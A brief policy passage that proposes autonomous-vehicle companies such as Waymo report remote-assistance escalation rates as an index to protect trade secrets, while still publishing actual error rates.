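Companies could protect some commercial secrets by publishing an index instead of the actual escalation rate. If Waymo set its 2024 level of answered requests per mile at 100 and reported 60 for 2026, outsiders could see that the rate had fallen 40% without learning the rate in either year. Companies would still need to publish actual error rates, because a halved error rate may be excellent or alarming depending on where it started.
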